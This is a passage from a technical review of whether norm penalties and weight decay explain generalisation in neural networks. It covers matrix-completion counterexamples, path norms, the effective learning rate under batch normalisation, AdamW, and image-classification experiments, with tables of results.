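The nuclear and Frobenius norms are smallest at $a = 0$. Razin and Cohen prove that keeping any norm near its minimum confines $a$ to a bounded interval. No exact fit has rank 1, but the fits come arbitrarily close to rank 1 as $a$ grows.

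Their proof that training can send $a$ to infinity depends on the sign of the determinant. Under their assumptions, a singular value that starts above zero never reaches zero in finite time, so the determinant of the product matrix keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, the product matrix can never equal an exact fit, whose determinant is $-1$, and it can approach one only if $a$ becomes very large. For example, if the two off-diagonal entries are 1 and the bottom-right entry is 0.01, a positive determinant requires $0.01a > 1$, so $a$ is above 100. As the loss goes to zero, $a$ goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

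A random start gives a positive determinant with probability one half if the entries are independent and symmetric about zero. So if the loss goes to zero, every norm grows without limit with probability at least one half. Shrinking the starting weights does not change the determinant's sign, so it does not prevent this growth.

Low rank does not help prediction here. Whatever the true value of the missing entry, the network's prediction eventually passes it and keeps growing, so the test error grows as the training error approaches zero.

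### How far the example reaches

The theorem assumes infinitesimal steps and a balanced start, in which $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$ for neighbouring factors. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove this only for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and rely on experiments for other cases.

Ordinary random weights are only approximately balanced, so the guarantees hold only for a limited time or until the norm reaches a certain size. A model with two factors must be exponentially closer to balanced than one with three to get a comparable guarantee. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, but the runs eventually departed from the predicted curve, much sooner with two factors than with three or four.

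Training can still miss the minimum nuclear norm when the known zero is replaced by a small positive number. If that entry is 0.1, the smallest nuclear norm is 2, at $a = 0.1$. A run with a positive determinant can approach an exact fit only with $a$ at 10 or more. All norms now stay bounded, but the nuclear norm is at least 10.1, about five times the minimum.

For larger matrices, Razin and Cohen place the same 2 by 2 block in one corner, with ones along the rest of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every norm again diverges from at least half of the starts, provided the loss goes to zero. Only one entry is missing and the other singular values stay at 1, so a 100 by 100 matrix approaches rank 99. The construction shows that no norm describes implicit bias in every problem, but it doesn't show that norms fail in typical problems. When enough entries are known, the experiments by Arora and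 colleagues still agree with the nuclear norm.

Strictly, the example does not refute the 2017 conjecture either, because the conjecture covers only training that converges to a finite matrix. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a formal counterexample. In a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix, the known entries are 1, 100 and 100 above the diagonal and their mirror images below it. Filling the diagonal with 100s gives a rank-2 matrix with nuclear norm 400. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal start instead puts 1, 10,000, 1 and 10,000 on the diagonal, which gives a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002.

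### What a penalty on the weights prefers

A squared penalty on $U$ and $V$ acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, by the identity above. In the 2 by 2 example, the exact fit with the smallest penalty therefore has $a = 0$, while training without a penalty sends $a$ to infinity for half of the random starts. In this case weight decay does not strengthen an existing bias of training.

Even with weight decay, training does not always reach the solution that the penalty favours. Weight decay shrinks balanced factors at equal rates, so the determinant still cannot change sign. Training that starts from a positive determinant and takes very small steps therefore cannot reach $a = 0$. The penalty does stop the weights from growing forever.

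The penalty changes with depth. With $L$ factors, *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) relates weight decay to a constraint on the sum of $\sigma^{2/L}$ over the singular values, which approaches the rank as $L$ grows. In the 4 by 4 example, the penalty is lower for the rank-2 matrix than for the rank-1 matrix with up to 13 factors, and higher from 14 onwards. In the 2 by 2 example, it is lowest at $a = 0$ at every depth, because the two singular values multiply to 1 and the sum is smallest when they are equal.

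### Whether low rank improves prediction

If training favours low rank, low rank might be what makes trained networks predict well. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* by changing the rank of trained image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, for 200 passes over the data. During 15 more passes, they periodically set the smallest singular values of each layer to zero, which lowers the rank, or capped the largest ones, which raises the effective rank by making the values more equal. They ran similar tests on a version without skip connections and on a fully connected network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

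| Network and data | Untouched | Rank lowered | Rank raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | 94.44 | 93.66 |
| Without skip connections, CIFAR-10 | 92.95 | 92.42 | 91.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.08 | 72.57 | 72.67 |
| Without skip connections, CIFAR-100 | 72.13 | 71.28 | 71.35 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 58.79 | 58.06 | 58.19 |

Goldblum and colleagues write in their introduction that encouraging high rank "often outperforms" encouraging low rank. These numbers give little support for that claim. Raising the rank beat lowering it in three of the five rows, by at most 0.13 points, and did worse in the other two by more than 0.7 points. Doing neither was best in every row. High rank did better mainly in adversarial training, where the network learns from images altered to fool it. In that setting, ResNet-18 reached 80.00% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with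 raised rank, against 78.34% with lowered rank.

The rank results have no error bars. The same paper's tests of norm penalties, which average ten runs, suggest that single runs of ResNet-18 vary by about 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 0.8 on CIFAR-100. The 0.22 points lost by lowering the rank may therefore be noise, but the full point lost by raising it probably isn't.

Their more cautious conclusion, that rank plays little or no role in this setting, fits the data better. But the experiment changed the rank only after the networks had learned the task, so it does not test whether a preference for low rank early in training leads to better fits. It also concerns the rank of each layer, whereas the matrix-completion results concern the rank of the whole network's product.

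Later work confirms that weight decay lowers the rank of layers, but the link between low rank and accuracy is weaker. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove that in a deep linear network with one output, every hidden weight matrix has rank 1 at any stationary point of training with weight decay. For non-linear homogeneous networks they prove a weaker bound that tightens as the decay gets stronger. Neither result depends on how well the network performs, and in their experiments the layers moved closer to rank 1 even in networks that misclassified many examples, so a low-rank layer does not show that a network fits well.

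The usual amount of weight decay may also be too small to matter for rank. Language models compare words using the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, so the factor identity implies that weight decay should lower the rank of this product. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), weight decay did lower the rank, but the default strength of 0.1 left the product close to full rank, while a strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes a similar threshold in fully connected regression networks, whose weights aligned with their features only at the largest of four strengths.

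Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared rank with generalisation in networks for images, speech and text. More weight decay gave lower effective rank in all of them. Lower rank was associated with better generalisation only "to a very rough degree", and performance collapsed when the rank fell too far. A fully connected network fitted both true and random labels perfectly, but its middle layers had much lower rank with the true labels. This comparison doesn't show whether low rank caused the better predictions, since true labels have shared structure that a low-rank network can use.

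Andriianov and colleagues lowered the rank directly. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, whereas their method subtracts the same amount from each, so the smallest reach zero first. In a language model with 257 million parameters, it cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 but raised the loss on held-out text by 1.10%. The lower rank did make such models easier to compress.

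The results were different when Andriianov and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 MNIST digits with 60% of the labels randomised. Their method beat ordinary weight decay by up to 17.78 percentage points on correctly labelled test images. Networks trained with it also memorised fewer of the wrong labels, so at least part of the gain probably came from fitting the training data less exactly, as with the ridge penalty on noisy data.

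## What the size of the weights means in a deep network

In a two-layer linear network, the nuclear norm of a matrix determines how small the norm of the weights that produce it can be. The relation is looser in a deep network with ReLU units, where the same function can have small or large weights. In networks with normalisation layers, the norm of most weights does not affect predictions. Weight decay still improves many of these networks, mainly by changing how they train.

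### One function, many norms

Take a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

$$f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux).$$

With $u = v = 1$, the chain outputs $x$ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, it computes the same function, but the squared norm of the weights is 100.01 instead of 2.

Every ReLU unit allows this, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) notes that scaling down the weights into a unit and scaling up the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on every test image while one has fifty times the squared norm of the other. The merit claim makes sense in a ReLU network only if each function is judged by the smallest squared norm that can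 produce it. For the chain, that minimum is 2, reached when both weights have the same size. A minimum-norm solution is always balanced in this way, but a trained network need not be.

Rescaling does affect later training. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$. Suppose the output for $x = 1$ is too low, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is $-1$, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step takes $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1.1)$ and the output to 1.21. The same step takes $(10, 0.1)$ to $(10.01, 1.1)$ and the output to about 11. Neyshabur and colleagues also saw rescaling affect training in networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. They picked hidden units at random, scaled up the weights into them and scaled down the weights out of them. SGD and AdaGrad did far worse from this start than from the balanced one, although both starts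 computed the same function.

### Measures that survive rescaling

The path norm avoids the problem. To compute it, we multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, then take the Euclidean length of the list of products. Both versions of the chain have a single path with product 1, so both have path norm 1. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 units and ten outputs has about 125 billion paths, but one forward pass with squared weights gives the sum of their squared products.

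Neyshabur and colleagues show that the path norm is the smallest value, over all rescalings, of the largest norm of the weights entering any one unit, raised to the power of the network's depth. In the chain, the largest incoming weight is 1 in one version and 10 in the other, and no rescaling gets it below 1. The proof in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) equalises the incoming norms of all units in a layer, adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate, and repeats this layer by layer.

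The product of the layers' norms is a cruder measure than the path norm because rescaling a single unit can change it, although scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor does not. In a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and all weights equal to 1, the product of the two Euclidean layer norms is 2. Multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to 10.1, while the path norm stays at $\sqrt2$. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) examines both kinds of measure as a basis for generalisation bounds.

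### The smallest norm as a property of the function

The total change in slope, which measured the norm in Park and colleagues' test with one input number, is part of a more general formula. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that for any curve half the smallest sum of squared weights, again leaving out the biases, is

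$$\max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The first term is the total change in slope, because a balanced unit adds $|uv|$ to half the squared norm, and $|uv|$ is how much the unit changes the slope at its kink. For the chain, the slope goes from 0 to 1, so this term is 1, which is half the squared norm of $(1,1)$. The second term matters for curves that never level off. The line $2x$ has no kink, but a ReLU network needs $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ to produce it everywhere, and half the squared norm of those two units is 4 when they are balanced.

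In this setting a small norm means a simple function, because the norm grows with the total change in slope. Suppose five training points, spaced one unit apart, all have the answer 0. A flat line fits them with no change in slope. If the middle answer is wrongly recorded as 1, the slopes between the points become 0, 1, $-1$ and 0, and the total change in slope rises to 4. With the points half a unit apart, it is 8. Fitting an error of a given size therefore takes larger weights as the data become denser, which supports El Harzli and colleagues' assumption that random labels need a growing norm. However, fitting a true rule with many sharp turns takes weights just as large as fitting noise.

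Savarese and colleagues also proved that joining the data points with straight lines always gives a minimum-norm fit, provided the slopes beyond the outermost points are chosen suitably. As in Park and colleagues' test, other curves can also be minimum-norm fits. Trained networks with 20 and 100 units fitted ten points with different curves, and both reached the minimum of 4.35.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) extended the formula to several inputs. It replaces the second derivative with the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along each input, raised to the power $(d+1)/2$ for $d$ inputs. The norm then adds up this quantity over flat slices through the input space. With three inputs, the norm involves fourth derivatives, so a function has to be smoother to have a bounded norm. Both results cover only networks with one hidden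 layer.

### Layers that ignore the scale of their weights

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which break the link between norm and function more thoroughly. Batch normalisation takes the weighted sum $w^\top x$ that a unit computes for each example in the current batch, subtracts the batch mean $\mu$ and divides by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$. The unit's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(s\,\frac{w^\top x - \mu}{\sigma} + b\right),$$

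where training also adjusts $s$ and $b$. If the weighted sums for three examples are 1, 3 and 5, the normalised values are $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the weights gives 2, 6 and 10, and the normalised values stay the same. This property is scale invariance.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that a squared-norm penalty cannot make such a layer's function simpler. Shrinking the weights makes the penalty as small as one likes and leaves every output unchanged. A path norm computed from the weights alone fails too, since halving the weights into a normalised unit halves every product that passes through it.

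Not every weight is scale-invariant. The last layer of an image classifier usually has no normalisation after it. Language models commonly use layer normalisation, which makes a layer invariant only when all its weights scale together, and their usual architecture, the standard transformer, is not exactly scale-invariant.

### The effective learning rate

The norm of scale-invariant weights still matters during training. Write $w = ru$, where $r$ is the norm and $u$ the direction, and let $g$ be the gradient at norm 1, that is, at $u$. The loss does not change along $w$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. When the weights are $r$ times as long, the same small change turns them by only $1/r$ as much, so the gradient at $w$ is $g/r$. A step of SGD gives

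$$ru - \eta\,\frac{g}{r} = r\left(u - \frac{\eta}{r^2}\,g\right).$$

When the weights have norm $r$, their direction changes as it would at norm 1 with a learning rate of $\eta/r^2$, called the effective learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, the effective learning rate is 0.1 at norm 1 and 0.001 at norm 10.

Because each step is perpendicular to the weights, it also lengthens them, adding $\eta^2\|g\|^2/r^2$ to the squared norm. Without weight decay the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. Weight decay first multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the new squared norm is

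$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 r^2 + \frac{\eta^2\|g\|^2}{r^2}.$$

The norm settles where this equals $r^2$. Dropping the tiny term in $(\eta\lambda)^2$ leaves

$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\,\|g\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Halving $\lambda$ doubles the right-hand side and raises the norm by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 19%. The effective learning rate is $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}/\|g\|$, so halving $\lambda$ lowers it by about 29%. In these layers $\lambda$ therefore acts as a second learning-rate setting. van Laarhoven states that this rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but the paper's formula for the norm implies $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Its experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also support $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, because the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

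At the balance point, each step turns the weights by an angle of $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, whatever the size of the gradient. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, this is about a quarter of a degree. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, stress that layers with very different gradients therefore end up turning at the same rate. They measured the rotation in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and in a small language model with extra normalisation. In both, the scale-invariant layers settled at the predicted values. Under plain SGD with the settings above, a small departure from the balance shrinks to about a third of its size in 25,000 steps, and a standard ResNet-50 run lasts about 450,000 steps.

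The derivation treats the gradient as mostly noise of a steady size. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derived an exact step-by-step rule for the effective learning rate and applied it to a regression problem without noise, where the balance point is unstable and the weights spiral away from it. Their formula implies that a small departure takes about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7 when $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, but only about 80 steps when $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the values in their network experiments. The instability therefore matters for strong decay but probably not for ordinary settings.

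### Whether the lower norm is what helps

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the penalty claim on image classifiers with batch normalisation. Applying weight decay only to the last layer, where it could limit the function, made little difference. Most of the gain in test accuracy came from applying it only to the normalised layers, where it could not limit the function.

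They then trained a network without weight decay, but after every pass over the data they rescaled each layer to the norm it had at that point in a run with decay. The rescaling itself changes no predictions and affects only how far later steps turn the weights. It reproduced almost all of the benefit of weight decay, and adding decay to the last layer supplied the rest. For normalised networks trained with SGD or Adam, this is strong evidence against the penalty claim. Weight decay lowers both the norm and the test error, but it lowers the error through the effective learning rate.

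Zhang and colleagues found a more traditional effect of weight decay in networks without batch normalisation. They measured the squared norm of the input-output Jacobian, which is large when small changes to an image change the output a lot. Weight decay cut it from 2,765 to 1,074 in a 32-layer network trained with SGD. With K-FAC, an optimiser that adjusts each step for the curvature of the loss, it fell from 2,115 to 64. Among networks that fitted all their training data, those with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. Weight decay seems to make the function simpler in these networks, although the relevant norm weights each direction by the curvature, unlike the Euclidean norm.

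Their remaining mechanism applies to K-FAC in normalised networks. K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate to keep its updates stable, and the curvature shrinks as the weights grow. When the weights are large, the constant dominates and K-FAC turns into ordinary gradient descent, which weight decay prevents.

A higher effective learning rate still needs some reason to improve test error. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, propose one based on the noise in SGD. A classifier without decay can drive its training loss towards zero by growing its weights, and the noise in its gradients then fades as well. Weight decay with a large learning rate stops the growth, so the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that the noisy weights then hover, on average, around a solution of

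$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(w)\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise and $J$ is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.

Their experiments support parts of this. ResNet-18 runs that ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised objective, had different test errors depending on the learning rate earlier in training. The objective therefore cannot explain the difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, test error depended mostly on the product $\eta\lambda$ and was lowest near 0.005. Larger values kept reducing the derivative term $J$ while test error rose again, so a smaller $J$ is not always better. The conjecture also fits the averaged weights better than the weights after a final phase at a low learning rate, where the trend across learning rates reversed. D'Angelo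 and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate changes the noise and therefore the solution.

They write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which is too strong. In their conclusion they write "seldom" instead. The gains from weight decay that Andriianov and colleagues reported on wrongly labelled digits are a plausible exception, because fitting the labels less exactly probably helped there.

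### Penalties and decay under Adam

As Loshchilov and Hutter showed, a squared-norm penalty and weight decay differ under Adam. Their alternative, AdamW, uses decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights directly. If $C^{-1}$ stands for the optimiser's rescaling, the two updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{penalty:}\quad & w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda\, C^{-1}w - \eta\, C^{-1}\nabla L(w),\\
\text{decoupled:}\quad & w \leftarrow w - \eta\lambda\, w - \eta\, C^{-1}\nabla L(w).
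\end{aligned}$$

Decoupled decay doesn't minimise the loss plus a squared norm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that it behaves more like a cap that keeps every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, though they note that nobody has proved convergence for AdamW. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, a squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ moves the best weight from 3 to 2.73. If we simplify Adam to downhill steps of fixed size, decoupled decay with the same $\lambda$ caps the weight at 10, so the weight still reaches 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty gives 1.5 and the cap gives 1.

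Kosson and colleagues show that under AdamW the norm of a scale-invariant vector of $C$ weights settles at $\sqrt{\eta C/(2\lambda)}$, which does not depend on the gradient. Halving $\lambda$ raises this norm by 41%, compared with 19% under SGD. Under Adam with a penalty, this norm does depend on the gradient, so layers turn at very different speeds. In a CIFAR-10 network the speeds varied by a factor of about 30, equivalent to a factor of about 1,000 in the learning rate. Forcing all layers to turn at the same speed roughly closed the accuracy gap between AdamW and Adam with a penalty.

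Kosson and colleagues also removed the shrinking. Their modified AdamW holds each unit's weight norm at its starting value and rotates its weights by the angle that decay would have produced. On image classification, it matched AdamW after light tuning. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.18 with either method and 3.21 without decay. The modified method never lowers the norm, so the benefit of decay in these cases comes from the rotation.

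### Weight decay in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so overfitting is not the main problem. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found almost no generalisation gap, even without weight decay. Decay still helped by lowering the training loss. They attribute this to the effective learning rate, which for AdamW is roughly $\eta/\|w\|$ rather than $\eta/\|w\|^2$. To test this, they trained a model without decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the effective rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves matched throughout.

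The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 fraction bits per number instead of 23, the runs without decay diverged. With longer text passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay failed late in training, and weight decay prevented this.

"Stability" can also refer to the curvature of the loss. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent diverges if the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Network training tends to raise the curvature to about this limit and then hover there while the loss bounces up and down. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that weight decay slows the rise in curvature. In a fully connected network with $\eta = 0.02$ and a decay of 0.02, the curvature settled near 80 instead of the expected 100, but the loss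 still bounced, so training was still unstable. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the oscillations.

Weight decay can also cause trouble late in training. At the SGD balance point, the ratio of the gradient norm to the weight norm is $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$, so it rises as training schedules lower $\eta$ towards the end. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) traced the late rise in gradient norm in long language-model runs to this effect. In one 120-million-parameter model, the gradient norm more than doubled near the end. Lowering $\lambda$ in proportion to $\eta$ keeps the ratio constant. This removed most of the rise and gave a lower loss.

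Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, applied the same rule to Muon, an optimiser that equalises the singular values of each update. With constant decay, the size of the weights in a 932-million-parameter model peaked early and then shrank steadily, while scaled decay kept it roughly constant. The scaled run, which had the larger weights, reached the constant-decay run's best validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Both runs used the same peak decay strength of 0.1, and a weaker constant decay might have closed part of the gap.

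## Image-classification tests of norm penalties

The simplest test of the penalty claim is to train the same network with and without a penalty and compare test accuracy. Most such tests date from 2016 to 2019 and use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Weight decay usually helped, often by only one or two percentage points, but these comparisons don't show whether the lower norm caused the gain. Two studies acted on the norm more directly, with conflicting results. Pulling the weights towards a larger norm did at least as well as weight decay on CIFAR, while minimising the norm and fitting the training data exactly lowered test error on MNIST.

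### Switching weight decay off

Alongside their random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels, with and without weight decay. Some runs also used data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, in this case random crops. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. AlexNet is an older convolutional network.

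| Network | Random crops | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.05 | 89.31 |
| Inception | no | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | no | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | yes | 81.22 | 79.66 |
| AlexNet | no | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | no | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Every network classified at least 99.8% of its training images correctly, so the comparisons are between nearly exact fits. Weight decay changed test accuracy by between $-0.26$ and $+1.56$ percentage points, whereas random crops added 3.0 to 3.9. The table has no error bars, so gaps of about a quarter of a point could be noise. The gains of a point or more all came from networks without batch normalisation, where the size of the weights can affect the function the network computes.

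The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because training accuracy also changed. They come from Inception v3, a larger network, and measure how often its top choice is right.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |

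Without augmentation, weight decay raised test accuracy by 7.4 points, but the network trained with it no longer fitted its training data. Part of the gain may therefore come from fitting the training set less closely, as with a ridge penalty on noisy data. The same network had reached 72.57% test accuracy earlier in training, before its accuracy fell. With augmentation, dropout and weight decay together added 4.9 points, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

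Weight decay also failed to prevent memorisation. Inception v3 learned 87.81% of the random ImageNet labels with decay, compared with 95.20% without. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception and the fully connected networks fitted random labels perfectly even with decay, although AlexNet failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". Their results support that conclusion about the need for a penalty, but it doesn't address whether a smaller norm is better.

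They ran a similar test on linear models, where the fit without a penalty is the minimum-norm solution. On MNIST this fit had a test error of 1.2%, and adding a penalty did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, with features from 32,000 random filters, a penalty cut the error from 17% to 15%. A penalty can therefore improve on even the exact minimum-norm fit, probably because the best predictor on those features does not fit every label.

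D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10. They held the total amount of training fixed, so the networks made 500 passes over the smallest subset, with 10,000 images, and a single pass over the largest, with 5 million. In the runs with many passes, networks trained with weight decay reached zero training error, and decay lowered the test error. In the single-pass run there was almost no generalisation gap, and decay improved accuracy only slightly. Weight decay can therefore help without preventing an exact fit, but this alone does not show that the norm is the reason.

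### Weight decay against data augmentation

If augmentation gives the larger gain, it might make decay unnecessary. Hernández-García and König tested this in *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) by removing weight decay and dropout from two published image classifiers, and extended the work in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018). The classifiers were All-CNN, a plain convolutional network, and WRN, a wide network with skip connections and about 36.5 million parameters. Light augmentation flips images and shifts them by up to 10%. Heavier augmentation also rotates, stretches and shears them and changes their contrast and brightness. Each cell below gives the test accuracy with decay and dropout, then without either.

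| Network and data | No augmentation | Light | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.04 / 84.53 | 93.26 / 93.26 | 93.08 / 93.55 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 66.50 / 57.99 | 70.85 / 69.26 | 70.59 / 71.25 |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | 58.09 / 56.53 | 63.35 / 63.79 | 60.15 / 61.37 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 91.44 / 89.56 | 95.01 / 94.71 | 95.60 / 95.47 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 71.67 / 68.16 | 77.58 / 77.08 | 76.96 / 77.30 |
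| WRN, ImageNet | 54.67 / 61.29 | 68.84 / 69.80 | 66.82 / 69.30 |

Without augmentation, the regularised networks did better in five of the six cases, by up to 8.5 points. With light augmentation, the gap was at most 1.6 points, in either direction. With heavier augmentation, the networks without decay or dropout did better in five of the six cases. Hernández-García and König kept the original papers' learning rates and schedules, which had been chosen for use with decay and dropout. This puts the networks without regularisation at a disadvantage, so the comparison understates how well they can perform.

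Their summary average, however, understates how much the regularisers help without augmentation. They report a mean relative gain from decay and dropout of 3.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.65 over seven cases. In the detailed results, All-CNN on CIFAR-100 gained 12.8%, which is too large for any set of seven numbers with that mean and spread. The average makes sense if it compares the regularised network's accuracy without batch normalisation (60.54%) with that of an unregularised network with batch normalisation. When the networks match in batch normalisation, removing decay and dropout from All-CNN on CIFAR-100 lowers accuracy unless augmentation is heavy.

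The main comparison also removes weight decay and dropout together. Extra runs with dropout but no decay partly separate their effects. For WRN on the CIFAR sets, removing only decay changed accuracy by about half a point at most. For All-CNN on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 90.04% to 77.99% without augmentation, and from 93.26% to 77.20% with light augmentation. Both of these lower accuracies are below what the same network reached with neither regulariser, so the damage came from combining dropout and batch normalisation without decay. The drops are therefore weak evidence about how useful a small norm is.

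Hernández-García and König also trained the networks on less data, and scored each one by dividing its accuracy by its own accuracy on the full data set. With half the data and no augmentation, the networks with decay and dropout kept 83.20% of their accuracy and the others 88.11%, so regularisation was harmful by this measure. But the regularised networks had been more accurate on the full data, and they remained more accurate on less. With 10% of CIFAR-10 and no augmentation, WRN scored 70.73% with regularisation and 60.39% without. With light augmentation the order reversed, and WRN scored 76.00% with regularisation and 79.19% without. The decay strengths had been set for the full data, so a fresh search might have changed the comparison again.

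The study reports the norms of the trained weights, which allow a rough test of the merit claim. For WRN on CIFAR-10 without decay or dropout, the norm rose from 139.0 with no augmentation to 170.4 with heavier augmentation, while accuracy rose from 89.56% to 95.47%. For All-CNN without augmentation, the network trained without decay or dropout had the smaller norm, 37.3 against 48.7, and the lower accuracy. Neither comparison is strong evidence against the merit claim, because augmentation changes the data the network must fit, dropout changes the training objective, and batch normalisation makes the norm of most weights irrelevant to the predictions.

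### Pulling the weights towards a larger norm

Goldblum and colleagues asked whether decay helps because it favours small norms. They replaced it with a penalty that favours a chosen norm $\mu$, which they call norm-bias:

$$R_\mu(w) = \left|\,\|w\|^2 - \mu^2\right|.$$

With $\mu = 0$ this is the usual squared-norm penalty. For any other $\mu$ and penalty strength $c$, each step of plain SGD first multiplies the weights by $1 - 2\eta c$ when the norm is above $\mu$ and by $1 + 2\eta c$ when it is below. The penalty therefore acts as weight decay when the norm is too large and as the reverse when it is too small, which keeps the norm close to $\mu$.

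To set the target, they trained a network with weight decay, recorded its final norm and chose $\mu$ slightly above it. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they used $\mu^2 = 2500$, a norm of 50, and $c = 0.005$. All networks trained for 300 passes over the data, with random crops and flips. Each figure below is the average test accuracy over ten runs. The last column is the lead of norm-bias over decay divided by the standard error of that difference, so a lead with a value under 2 could easily be due to chance. "Normalised" means they standardised the pixel values before training, and "raw" means they did not.

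| Data | Network | No decay | Decay | Norm-bias | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw | ResNet-18 | 93.46 | 94.06 | 94.86 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, raw | DenseNet-40 | 89.26 | 92.27 | 92.49 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, raw | MobileNetV2 | 92.88 | 92.88 | 93.50 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, normalised | ResNet-18 | 93.40 | 94.76 | 94.99 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, normalised | DenseNet-40 | 90.78 | 92.26 | 92.46 | 2.8 |
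| CIFAR-10, normalised | MobileNetV2 | 92.84 | 93.64 | 93.64 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, normalised | ResNet-20 with Fixup | 10.00 | 91.42 | 91.55 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, normalised | Fully connected | 58.88 | 58.95 | 59.13 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, normalised | ResNet-18 | 71.73 | 74.66 | 75.90 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, normalised | DenseNet-40 | 65.61 | 68.98 | 69.24 | under 1 |
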